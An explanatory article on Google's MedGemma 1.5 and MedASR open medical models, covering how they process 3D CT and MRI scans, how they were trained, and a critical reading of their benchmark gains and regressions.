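# MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR: Google's open models for 3D scans and medical dictation

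## What Google released, and the background needed to follow it

MedGemma 1.5 is an AI model that takes medical images and text as input and responds in text. Google released it on 13 January 2026 for developers to download. The main advance over the previous version is that it accepts three-dimensional scans, the stacks of images that CT and MRI machines produce. It also handles whole microscope slides of tissue, pairs of chest X-rays from different dates, and lab reports. MedASR is a much smaller model that turns a doctor's dictation into written text (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition).

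The two models do different jobs and share no components, but Golden and Mahvar (2026) present them together in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. They suggest using MedASR to transcribe a doctor's speech and giving the transcript to MedGemma as a prompt. They call both models starting points that a developer must adapt and validate for a particular use, and they rule out letting the raw outputs directly guide diagnosis or treatment. Google's published scores are for the models as downloaded, before any developer has adapted or validated them.

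### The order of the releases

Both models belong to Health AI Developer Foundations (HAI-DEF), a programme that Google opened in November 2024. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) justifies the programme mostly on grounds of cost. A hospital or start-up that trains a medical model from scratch needs a lot of computing power and data, and it has to pay experts to label the data. HAI-DEF supplies models that Google has already trained on medical material, so developers only have to adapt them to their own tasks. Google Research's launch post, *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models*, introduced three models. Each turned one kind of medical image into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the image, and none of them wrote text. A developer could then train a small program to sort the embeddings into, say, "disease" and "no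 disease".

MedGemma 1 followed in May 2025. Google built it on Gemma 3, its family of general-purpose open models, and released a 4-billion-parameter version that accepted images and text and a 27-billion-parameter version that accepted only text. In July, *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) announced a 27-billion-parameter version that also accepted images and a separate release of MedSigLIP, the part of the system that reads images.

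Google announced MedASR on 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before it released MedGemma 1.5. Google's *Model documentation* gives MedASR's creation date as 18 December, and Slator's *Google Launches MedASR, an Open Medical Speech-to-Text Model* also puts the release in late 2025. Golden and Mahvar wrote that they had "recently released" it. Press coverage from January 2026 can give the impression that MedASR first appeared that month. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* has Google introducing the new MedGemma "alongside MedASR", and Radiology Business' headline, *Google rolls out 2 new open access AI models*, describes both as new.

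MedGemma 1.5 came only in a 4-billion-parameter size. For harder text work, Golden and Mahvar directed developers to the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 1. Detailed papers followed later. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described the new MedGemma in April, and *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) described the speech model in May. A successor, MedGemma 2, arrived at the end of the year (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*).

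Google keeps a dated list of its health AI releases. With the papers and the successor added, the sequence runs as follows.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | Med-Gemini, research models for medical images and genetic data |
| 21 October 2024 | CT Foundation, a tool that turns a CT scan into an embedding |
| 25 November 2024 | The HAI-DEF programme |
| 22 May 2025 | MedGemma 1: 4B (images and text) and 27B (text only) |
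| 9 July 2025 | MedGemma 1 27B with image input; MedSigLIP |
| 19 December 2025 | MedASR |
| 13 January 2026 | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
| April 2026 | Technical report on MedGemma 1.5 |
| May 2026 | Paper on MedASR |
| 3 December 2026 | MedGemma 2 |

### What a CT or MRI scan contains

CT, or computed tomography, measures how strongly each point in the body weakens X-rays. The scanner rotates an X-ray source around the patient and records how much of the beam gets through from each direction. A computer then uses those recordings to calculate a value for each small block of tissue. The values are in Hounsfield units, a fixed scale on which air is about −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone is several hundred or more, so a given value means roughly the same thing on any scanner.

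Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves instead of X-rays. The magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body, most of which are in water and fat. A pulse of radio waves knocks them out of line, and the scanner picks up the faint radio signal they give off as they settle back. The nuclei settle at different speeds in different tissues, which produces the contrast in the image. By changing the timing of the pulses, the operator can image the same knee or brain several times, with fluid bright in one set of images and dark in another. MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale, so the brightness of a point has meaning only relative to the rest of the scan.

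Either machine produces a volume, a three-dimensional scan that hospitals store as a stack of parallel 2D images called slices. An axial slice cuts across the body at right angles to its long axis. According to *Taking medical imaging embeddings 3D* (Kiraly and Traverse, 2024), CT slices are usually stored as separate files in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, until software combines them into a volume. Radiologists scroll through the stack because one slice is often ambiguous. A small bright disc in the lung could be a nodule or a blood vessel running straight through the slice, and the slices above and below usually show which it is.

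### How the model reads an image, and why a volume does not fit

MedGemma is a vision-language model: an image encoder joined to a language model. The language model can't take in pixels; it processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It generates text by computing how likely each possible next token is given the sequence so far, picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating.

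The image encoder converts pixels into a form the language model can process. MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, has 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It accepts a 2D colour image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into a grid of small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. The system then merges neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain. Each token is a list of numbers in the same form that the language model uses internally for words, so image tokens can sit between pieces of text in a prompt. For example, a prompt might contain a question, then the 256 image tokens, then the patient's history. The language model processes all of this as one sequence and writes its answer.

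The encoder learned from pairs of images and texts. Training adjusted the encoder until an X-ray and a sentence describing it produced similar lists of numbers. Google began with SigLIP, an encoder for ordinary pictures, and trained it further on more than 33 million medical pairs, according to *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025). About 32.6 million of those pairs used small patches of microscope slides, while CT contributed about 60,000 single slices and MRI about 48,000.

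The encoder accepts width, height and three colour channels, but not depth, so it cannot take in a 3D volume directly. MedGemma 1 was therefore limited to 2D images, and its developers left 3D volumes out of the training data. A user could show it one CT slice, but somebody had to choose the slice first, which is hard without already knowing where the problem is. The training data was skewed in the same way, because Google had picked the additional CT and MRI slices that radiologists' reports tied to abnormal findings.

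MedGemma 1.5 keeps a 2D encoder and works around the limit by encoding the slices one at a time and passing the whole series to the language model. This makes the input long. At 256 tokens per slice, a scan of 100 slices takes up 25,600 tokens, not counting the user's question. The context of MedGemma 1, meaning the amount of text and image it can take at once, was at least 128,000 tokens according to Google's *medgemma 4b pt* (2025), but memory tends to run short well before that. The encoder also processes each slice without reference to its neighbours, so the language model alone has to tell a nodule from a vessel across several slices.

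### Google's earlier work on 3D scans

Google had tried two different ways of handling 3D scans before. One was Med-Gemini, released in May 2024, a set of medical versions of Google's large closed model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini could already process video as a sequence of frames, so the developers treated a CT scan as a video, with depth in place of time. They trained the 3D version on 657,719 CT volumes with their radiology reports, then had it write reports. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes an expert review of 92 head and neck scans, in which 53% of the AI reports were clinically acceptable. This was a first for a model of this type, but nearly half the reports failed, and the review covered only one region of the body.

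CT Foundation, from October 2024, took in a CT volume and returned an embedding of 1,408 numbers rather than text. Kiraly and Traverse describe how Google trained it on more than half a million volumes, then tested whether small classifiers could find disease from the embeddings alone. The six medical tasks included finding bleeding in the skull, kidney stones and lung cancer. Google scored the classifiers by area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Even with limited training data, they scored above 0.8 on all but one of the harder tasks. Developers could train the classifiers on an ordinary processor, but they needed a new classifier for every question, had to send the scans to Google's servers, and could use the results only for research.

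By the end of 2024, Google had a closed model that could write about a CT volume and a research tool that could summarise one in numbers. Google did not yet have a model that a hospital could download, run on its own machines and ask about a 3D scan in plain language.

### Size, open weights and fine-tuning

MedGemma 1.5 has 4 billion parameters, a number that matters mainly because they have to fit in memory. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 8 gigabytes. A good desktop graphics card can hold that, though the tokens need some additional memory. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, reduces the total to about 2 gigabytes. The 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so most users would need a server to run it at that precision. Golden and Pilgrim say that every model in the 2025 collection runs on a single graphics processor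 and that developers can adapt the 4-billion-parameter one to mobile hardware. MedASR is much smaller, with 105 million parameters.

A model this small can run offline, so scans and recordings never have to leave the building. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping MedASR small. But a smaller model also knows less. In tests by Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, MedGemma 1.5 4B correctly answered 69% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while the older 27-billion-parameter MedGemma answered 85%.

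Both models have open weights, which means anyone can download the parameters, though Google's licence restricts their use. The alternative is an API, where the model stays on the company's servers and users send it their data. Golden and Pilgrim point out that a downloaded model doesn't change. A company can change the model behind an API without much notice, but a hospital that has spent months checking a downloaded model knows it will be the same next year.

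Anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for a particular task. A clinic with several thousand of its own labelled knee scans could use them to adjust the model's parameters, which would make it better on knees and perhaps worse on something else. When Google fine-tuned MedGemma 1 to look up information in electronic health records, the model made half as many errors.

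### How the tests are scored

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It can be very misleading when a condition is rare. If 5 patients in 100 have a tumour, a program that always outputs "no tumour" is 95% accurate but detects no tumours. A balanced test set avoids this by including equal numbers of cases with and without the condition, so guessing scores 50%. Google's internal CT and MRI tests are balanced.

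Each of those tests covers several conditions. Google reports a macro average, which means it scores each condition separately and then averages the results, so a condition with 40 test cases counts as much as one with 400.

Where positive cases are rare and the test set is not balanced, researchers often use the F1 score instead. It combines precision (of the cases the model flagged, the share that really had the condition) with recall (of the cases that had the condition, the share the model flagged):

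$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A model with 80% precision that finds only 20% of the tumours gets an F1 of 32%, while the plain average would be 50%.

The measure for dictation is the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a doctor dictates ten words and the software gets one wrong and drops another, the WER is 20%. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

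Google gives one of its two headline improvements in percentage points and the other in relative terms. If an error rate falls from 10% to 5%, it has fallen by 5 percentage points, or by 50% in relative terms. Golden and Mahvar report that average accuracy at classifying disease-related findings on MRI scans rose by 14 percentage points, from 51% with MedGemma 1 to 65% with MedGemma 1.5. They also report that MedASR made 82% fewer errors on an internal set of medical dictations than Whisper large-v3, a general-purpose speech recogniser from OpenAI. MedASR's WER was 5.2%, compared with 28.2% for Whisper.

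## How MedGemma 1.5 was trained, and what it lost

MedGemma 1.5 has the same architecture as MedGemma 1, so Google got the new abilities by changing the training. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describes three kinds of training. Google trained the language model further on medical images paired with text. It then added distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

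### Further training on images and text

In the first stage, the language model receives a scan and the start of its radiology report, and predicts the next token. If the report reads "There is a small stone in the left kidney", training adjusts the parameters to make "kidney" more likely after "in the left". Over hundreds of thousands of scans, this links patterns in the image tokens to the words radiologists use for them.

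The table shows what Google added to the material it had used for MedGemma 1.

| Material | Training examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with reports | 605,732 | A large hospital system in India |
| Whole pathology slides with diagnoses | 335,825 | Internal collection |
| CT studies | 282,963 | A US network of outpatient imaging centres |
| MRI studies | 167,674 | A US network of outpatient imaging centres |
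| Skin images | 153,708 | Three collections, one of them from Japan |
| Chest X-rays with anatomy marked | 39,968 | Chest ImaGenome, a public dataset |
| Health questions from users | 33,882 | Synthetic |
| Questions about patient records | 9,809 | Synthetic |
| Lab reports | 8,250 (22,159 pages) | Two real collections and one synthetic |

The change in the CT and MRI rows is bigger than it looks from the numbers, because each example in MedGemma 1's training was a single slice, while each example here is a study of up to 85 slices. But the scans all come from one network of outpatient centres, where most patients arrive by appointment, so emergencies such as a fresh brain haemorrhage are probably rarer than in a hospital. The network's scanners and reporting habits may also differ from those elsewhere.

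Google also mixed in some of the general text and images used to train Gemma 3, the model MedGemma is built on. Developers usually do this to keep new training from overwriting old abilities. According to *MedGemma Technical Report*, medical images had a 10% weight in the mixture for MedGemma 1. Google gives no such figure for MedGemma 1.5.

### What the frozen encoder implies

Google kept the image encoder frozen throughout, with the same parameters as in MedGemma 1, and trained only the language model. A frozen encoder always turns the same image into the same tokens, so developers can save a lot of computing by generating the tokens once and reusing them. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this method, which Google also used for MedGemma 1.

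None of the new CT and MRI studies improved the encoder, which had learned from relatively few CT and MRI slices. If the encoder loses a faint shadow when it reduces a slice to 256 tokens, the language model cannot recover it.

The encoder also never learned to relate one slice to the next, so the language model has to make all of these links through attention, the operation by which each layer combines information from different tokens. MedGemma 1.5 inherits Gemma 3's design, in which five of every six layers are "local" to save memory. In these layers, a token can draw on a span of only 1,024 tokens, or about four slices at 256 tokens per slice. Only the remaining "global" layers can directly compare slices further apart, such as those showing the top and bottom of a long tumour. Information can still travel further indirectly, passing from neighbour to neighbour over several layers.

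Gemma 3's developers found that short spans barely harmed the model's predictions, but they tested this on text-only models. The result doesn't show whether short spans are also harmless for a stack of 85 slices.

### Distillation, with an example

Ordinary training uses one correct token at each position, the one in the report. Distillation instead uses the teacher model's probabilities for the next token, which contain more information. After "a small stone in the left", a teacher might give "kidney" 70%, "ureter" 20% and "renal" 5%, with the last 5% spread over thousands of other tokens. The student model then learns that "ureter" is a reasonable next word and "lung" is not, which it could not learn from "kidney" alone.

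Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and saving a probability for each of them at every position would take an enormous amount of storage. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) gives this cost as the reason for keeping only part of a teacher's output. Google samples 256 tokens per position, with likelier tokens more likely to be in the sample. It sets the rest to zero and rescales the sampled probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $S$ is the sample, $p_i$ the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, the student's training minimises the cross-entropy $L$:

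$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}, \qquad L = -\sum_{i \in S} \tilde p_i \ln q_i$$

For a small example, suppose the sample holds only the three named tokens. Dividing the teacher's figures by 0.95 gives 73.7%, 21.1% and 5.3%. A student that gives the three tokens 40%, 10% and 5% has a loss of about 1.32. If training moves those probabilities to 70%, 20% and 5%, the loss falls to about 0.76.

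Most of the discarded tokens, which make up more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, have almost no probability. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which a few tokens held most of the teacher's probability, and other work in which discarding too many tokens made the student worse.

MedGemma 1.5 takes the 256-token method from Gemma 3, but its choice of teachers is new. MedGemma 1 had a large general teacher that supplied answers to medical text questions. For version 1.5, Google used an improved general teacher and trained extra teachers on its CT, MRI and pathology collections. Google does not name the general teacher or give the size of any of the teachers.

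### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For pathology slides, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the pathologist's wording appears in the output in the same order. This reward is crude because if the pathologist wrote "negative for malignancy", an output of "positive for malignancy" still matches two of the three words.

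MedGemma 1's developers found that reinforcement learning on images generalised better than further training on fixed answers, so it was the only method they used for images at this late stage. MedGemma 1.5 combines reinforcement learning with distillation. Sellergren, Gao and colleagues credit the better text scores to improvements in both, but they publish no results for a model trained with only one of them, so the contribution of each is unknown.

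### The gains on text

The scores in the table below are percentages. They measure accuracy, except on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about radiology images, where they measure word overlap with a reference answer. The Gemma 3 column gives the scores before medical training.

| Test | Questions | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 76.8 |
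| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 45.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| MMLU Med | 3,685 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 78.3 |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| AfriMed-QA | 25 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 74.8 |
| EHRQA | 3,800 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 89.6 | 87.3 |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 12,032 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 33.8 | – |
| SLAKE | 1,061 | 40.2 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
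| VQA-RAD | 2,248 | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 46.9 |

MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1% on MedQA, the exam-style test, up from 64.4%, or about 60 more correct answers. Part of the gain may come from changes to the prompts. Google rewrote them for MedGemma 1.5 and, on seven of the text tests including MedQA, added an instruction to "think silently if needed". On AfriMed-QA, the model answered one more question correctly than before.

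EHRQA shows the largest rise, from 67.6% to 89.6%. It tests whether a model can find facts in a patient's electronic health record, with 200 questions on each of 19 invented patients whose records were generated by a program called Synthea. Google left EHRQA's training questions out of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1, which scored slightly below plain Gemma 3, and added them to the 4B model's training in version 1.5. The rise therefore shows that the model learned this task from examples of it, but is little evidence of how well it would do on other records.

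EHRNoteQA is a better guide to those. Its questions are about real hospital discharge summaries, and Google used none of it in training. The score rose from 79.4% to 80.4%, a gain of roughly ten questions.

### Are the regressions minor?

Golden and Mahvar announced the gains on MedQA and EHRQA but mentioned no losses. The technical report, published three months later, describes "minor regressions" on some older tests and names SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The description is fair for VQA-RAD, where the score fell by less than two points.

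MedGemma 1.5's score on SLAKE fell by 12.5 points. Google argues that the test scores word overlap and that its reference answers follow no standard form. This complaint is reasonable, because a model that correctly answers "lung on the left side" when the reference answer is "left lung" gets an F1 of only 57%. According to a copy on Hugging Face of Google's model card, the document that lists a model's uses and scores, Google also optimised version 1.5 less for SLAKE's format.

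The same card also reports accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions, where phrasing matters much less. That accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.8%, so the new model makes nearly 40% more errors than the old one on these simpler questions. Format therefore probably explains much of the original drop, but not all of it.

The drop on PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, is harder to judge. The score fell from 73.4% to 67.6%, a difference of 29 questions out of 500, and with so few questions each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The model card gives a slightly higher score for version 1.5, 68.2%. But by either figure, the model does no better than Gemma 3 did before any medical training, even though MedGemma's training data included PubMedQA examples.

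The drop on MMLU Pro, a large test of general knowledge and reasoning mostly outside medicine, is much less likely to be due to chance. The score fell from 39.1% to 33.8%, which is about 640 more wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B scored 43.6% before two rounds of medical training lowered its score by more than a fifth. Google reports this in an appendix, where it no longer uses the word "minor" and describes a clear trade-off. It suggests that intensive training on images may have reduced a small model's general abilities, and it considers the trade-off worthwhile.

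Small size can't fully explain the loss, because the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 lost about the same proportion as the 4-billion-parameter version. It scored 60.2% on MMLU Pro, about a tenth lower than the 67.5% scored by the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Mixing in Gemma's original data did not prevent the further decline in version 1.5.

A tool that only sorts scans may never need general knowledge, but one that has to combine a scan with a long referral letter, follow unusual instructions and explain its answer might well need it. Developers of the second kind of tool should test MedGemma 1.5 on those tasks before replacing MedGemma 1 with it.

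### Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size

Google also compared MedGemma 1.5 with Qwen3 VL 4B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba with no medical specialisation. Qwen scored higher on seven of the eight medical text tests in the table, sometimes by a wide margin, as on MedQA (77% against 69%) and the real discharge summaries (91% against 80%). MedGemma scored higher only on EHRQA, the test whose training questions Google had used to train it.

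On images, though, MedGemma did better than Qwen. It scored 77% against Qwen's 42% at grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and 70% against 42% on questions about patches of pathology slides. Google had trained MedGemma on data from the same collections as some of these tests, which helps it. But MedGemma was also well ahead (an F1 of 48% against 34%) on CheXpert, a chest X-ray set that Google did not use to develop MedGemma 1 and that is not among the additions for version 1.5. On CT and MRI volumes, Qwen scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

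One of MedGemma's claimed wins over Qwen is doubtful. Sellergren, Gao and colleagues cite MedXpertQA's combined text and image questions as evidence that MedGemma is better, with 26.4% against Qwen's 21.9%. But the model card gives MedGemma 1.5 only 20.9% on that test, which would put Qwen slightly ahead. Google does not explain the difference, though it warns that changing the prompt sometimes moved scores significantly.

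Qwen's developers trained their model differently, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). After a short opening stage with the encoder and language model frozen, they trained all the parts together on about 2 trillion tokens. They kept text-only material in the mixture to protect the model's language ability and raised its share as the inputs grew longer. Their largest model, with 235 billion parameters, beat its text-only counterpart on most language tests. So a model can learn to process images without getting worse at text, at least with that much data and computing power.

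The comparison also partly reflects the base models. Qwen3 VL came out about half a year after Gemma 3. Gemma 3 4B scored 51% on MedQA, and MedGemma's medical training added 18 points but still left it behind a newer general model. A newer base may have helped Google's next version too. The small MedGemma 2, built on Gemma 4, scores 82.3% on MedQA, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

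## CT: how a scan becomes 85 images, and how well the model reads them

Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on more CT studies than MRI studies, yet its CT accuracy improved less. On Google's internal CT test, where guessing scores 50%, average accuracy rose from 58% to 61%. On a public set of chest scans not used in its development, the model did about half as well as the best classifiers built for CT. These results are partly due to how the system prepares a scan before the model receives it.

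### From the scanner to an answer

A chest CT might have 340 slices, each 1 mm thick, which together cover 34 cm of the body. Google's software first checks which volumes in the study it can use. According to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, a volume qualifies if it has at least five slices, all axial, equally thick and no larger than 512 by 512 pixels. This excludes the front and side views that radiologists often also look at.

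The software then stacks the qualifying slices. If there are more than 85, it picks 85 at even intervals, so in this example it keeps one slice in four. It enlarges each slice to 896 by 896 pixels, which adds no detail, and the encoder turns each one into 256 tokens:

$$85 \times 256 = 21{,}760 \text{ image tokens}$$

Each image in the prompt has a short text label with its slice number. A question about one condition, such as whether the scan shows a kidney stone, follows the last slice. The model may write out its reasoning, but it has to finish with "yes" or "no". To ask about another condition, Google runs the whole series again with a new question.

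Google limited scans to 85 slices because of the memory needed for training. Each training example also had to include the reason for the scan and the radiologist's findings, and Google wanted to keep the total below 32,000 tokens. All 340 slices would take 87,040 tokens, which still fits in the model's context of 128,000. A developer with enough memory could send the full scan, but Google never trained or tested the model on more than 85 slices, so it is unknown whether more would give better answers.

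### What gets lost on the way

In the example, the software discards 255 of the 340 slices. It keeps one 1 mm slice every 4 mm, leaving 3 mm gaps. A 2 mm kidney stone has a one-in-four chance of lying entirely inside a gap, where the model cannot detect it. A 6 mm lung nodule will always show up, but in one or two images instead of six or seven. The model then has fewer neighbouring slices to compare, which makes it harder to tell the nodule from a blood vessel.

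The gaps between images can be wider than this. A CT scanner can compute several versions of a scan from the same X-ray recordings, for example a smooth one for soft tissue and a sharp one for lung and bone. Google's software puts all the versions in one stack and picks the 85 images from that. With two versions of the 340-slice scan, the stack has 680 slices and the software keeps one in eight. Each version then contributes about 42 images, 8 mm apart.

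Detail within each slice is limited too. The 256 tokens form a 16 by 16 grid, so if the slice shows 35 cm of the body, each token represents a square about 2.2 cm across. A 6 mm nodule fills about 6% of that square. The encoder processes finer patches before merging them, so the token can still carry some information about the nodule, but it also represents everything around it.

The model also receives no scale. The slice numbers give the order of the images but not the distance between them, and Google's prompts don't include pixel size. This matters for aortic aneurysms, which doctors define mainly by the aorta's width in centimetres. Without a scale, the model has to estimate the width by comparing the aorta with nearby structures such as the spine.

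A developer who knows which organ matters can avoid some of these losses by sending only the slices that show it. At 1 mm each, 85 consecutive slices cover 8.5 cm, most of a kidney's length.

### Turning Hounsfield units into colours

The values in a CT scan span more than 2,000 Hounsfield units (HU), from air to the densest bone, but each colour channel of MedGemma's encoder has only 256 levels of brightness. Squeezing 2,048 HU into one channel would make each level cover 8 HU, and many differences between soft tissues would nearly disappear.

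Radiologists have the same problem with their screens. They solve it with windows, which means they choose a range of HU to spread from black to white and let everything outside it go fully black or fully white. They change the window as they move from lung to liver to bone. Google gives the encoder three windows at once by using the red, green and blue channels of a colour image:

- Red covers −1,024 to 1,024 HU, which is almost everything from air to dense bone.
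- Green covers −135 to 215 HU, for soft tissue such as the organs of the abdomen. Google chose green because this channel contributes most to the overall brightness of a colour image.
- Blue covers 0 to 80 HU, for small differences within the brain and for fresh bleeding.

For a window that runs from $L$ to $U$, a point with the value $H$ gets the brightness level

$$v = 255 \times \frac{H - L}{U - L}$$

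with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 255 set to 255. Brain tissue has a value of about 35 HU and fresh blood about 60 HU, and the table shows what the formula does to them.

| Channel | Brain tissue (35 HU) | Fresh blood (60 HU) | Difference in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 131.9 | 135.0 | 3.1 |
| Green | 123.9 | 142.1 | 18.2 |
| Blue | 111.6 | 191.3 | 79.7 |

The blood is almost the same shade as the brain around it in the red channel, but in the blue channel the difference between them takes up nearly a third of the whole range.

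The lungs show up less clearly. Healthy lung is mostly air and has a value of around −850 HU, far below the lower limits of the green and blue windows, so it is completely black in both. Only the red channel gives the encoder the fine detail of the lung tissue. Emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue and leaves larger pockets of air, can lower the value to about −950 HU, which changes the red channel by about 12 levels. A window made for lungs would show this change more clearly, but Google wanted one set of windows for heads, chests and abdomens.

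MRI has no fixed units, so Google can't use windows there and rescales each volume by its own darkest and brightest points.

### One published example

Golden and Mahvar illustrate the new ability with a picture showing some abdominal CT slices, the model's response, and a board-certified thoracic radiologist's comments on the response's quality. A second picture does the same for a pair of chest X-rays.

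The radiologist apparently found some mistakes. Golden and Mahvar warn that inaccurate outputs "beyond those shown here" are possible, which implies that at least one of the published responses is partly wrong. They also write that the 3D abilities "are in their early stages and remain imperfect". Google deserves credit for publishing a specialist's comments alongside the output, but you can't tell how often the model is wrong from a single scan chosen by its developer.

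### The internal test

Google's main CT test has 1,229 examples from the same network of US outpatient centres that supplied the CT training data, although none of the test scans appeared in training. It covers seven conditions:

- in the head, bleeding;
- in the chest, calcium deposits in the heart and suspicious lung nodules;
- in the abdomen and pelvis, aortic aneurysm, kidney stones, tumours and appendicitis.

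To score the answers, Google used the radiologists' reports to determine which scans showed each condition. A program first searched the reports for phrases that suggested a condition was present. Gemini then extracted a label from the text, and a cardiothoracic radiologist checked a random subset. Google counted a condition as absent if the report ruled it out or didn't mention it.

That last rule puts some errors into the labels. A radiologist who is looking for a tumour may not mention a little calcium in the heart of an 80-year-old. If the model detects the calcium, Google marks the correct answer as wrong. If this affected one in ten of the "absent" cases in a balanced test, where half the cases are "absent", a perfect reader would score 95%. Label errors of that size would matter for a model that scored 93%, but they can't explain a score of 61%.

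| Model | Average accuracy on seven CT conditions (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.0 |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 58.2 |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 57.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 52.8 |

MedGemma 1.5 did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's large closed models, which is impressive for a model that fits on a desktop graphics card. But none of the eight models did well. Suppose MedGemma 1.5 is right 61% of the time, both when a condition is present and when it is absent. If 50 of 1,000 patients had the condition, it would find about 30 of them and miss about 20. It would also wrongly flag about 370 healthy patients, so only about one in thirteen flagged patients would have the condition.

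The model's scores may also differ widely between conditions. If it scored 90% on bleeding in the head, where the blue window helps, and about 56% on each of the other six conditions, the average would still be 61%. Google doesn't publish the separate scores, so developers have to test the model on the condition they want to use it for, such as kidney stones.

### Is the 3-point gain real?

Each score has some sampling error, because a different set of 1,229 examples would have given a slightly different result. If the examples are independent, the standard error of MedGemma 1.5's score is

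$$\sqrt{\frac{0.611 \times 0.389}{1229}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The error for MedGemma 1 is about the same. For the difference between two such scores, the standard error is about 2 points, so the measured gain of 2.9 points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 7. On this calculation, the true gain could be zero.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of scans. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The gain would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance if exactly one of the two models was right on fewer than about 27% of the examples, but Google doesn't publish how often that happened. The number of questions may also not be 1,229. Google describes the sample for each condition as perfectly balanced, which would make the total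 even, so 1,229 may be the number of scans, with some used for more than one question.

Even if the gain is real, it is small given the extra 283,000 CT studies and a special teacher model. One reason may be that MedGemma 1 was already decent, because Google had chosen many of its CT slices for their abnormal findings. In *Criteria for Selecting High-Quality Medical Image Data*, a thread on a Google forum, an engineering manager explained that a program had searched radiology reports for slice numbers and paired each of those slices with the relevant part of the report. So MedGemma 1 had learned what many abnormalities look like in a single slice, and some of that knowledge seems to carry over to a stack of 85.

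Google's prompts for the internal test also included the patient's history from the original report, which can hint at the answer. A history of "sudden pain in the side, suspected stone" makes a kidney stone more likely before anyone has looked at the scan, and "follow-up of known aneurysm" practically answers the question. Doctors also know the history, so it is reasonable to supply it, but the 61% score then reflects both the text and the images. Google could have separated the two by repeating the test without images, but it reports no such run. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 VL scored only between 53% and 55%, which suggests that the histories don't make the questions easy, at least for small general models.

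### CT-RATE, a test on unfamiliar scans

CT-RATE is a public collection of 25,692 chest CT scans from 21,304 patients. Software extracted labels for 18 abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, from the scans' reports. Google didn't use any of the scans to develop MedGemma, and the prompt for this test doesn't include a patient history, so CT-RATE is a better guide to how well the model reads images from an unfamiliar source.

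The test uses 1,558 scans from CT-RATE's validation set. Most of the conditions appear in only a minority of scans, so Google reports macro F1 instead of accuracy. MedGemma 1.5 scored 26.9%, up from 23.5% for MedGemma 1. The internal test also showed a gain of about 3 points, which makes it more likely that the model really did improve at CT.

Hugging Face's *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*, a copy of Google's model card, shows that the gain came from recall. Averaged over the 18 conditions, recall rose from 34.1% to 42.0%, while precision barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.2%. On average, the new model finds more of the abnormalities but still misses more than half, and only about a third of its positive results for a given condition are correct.

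The F1 of 27% is well below the harmonic mean of these averages (34.2% and 42.0%), which is almost 38%. This is because macro F1 averages the 18 conditions' separate F1 scores, and the model's precision and recall must be far apart on many of the conditions. For example, if one condition had 90% precision and 5% recall, and another had 10% precision and 90% recall, precision and recall would both average around 50%, but the F1 scores would be only about 9% and 18%.

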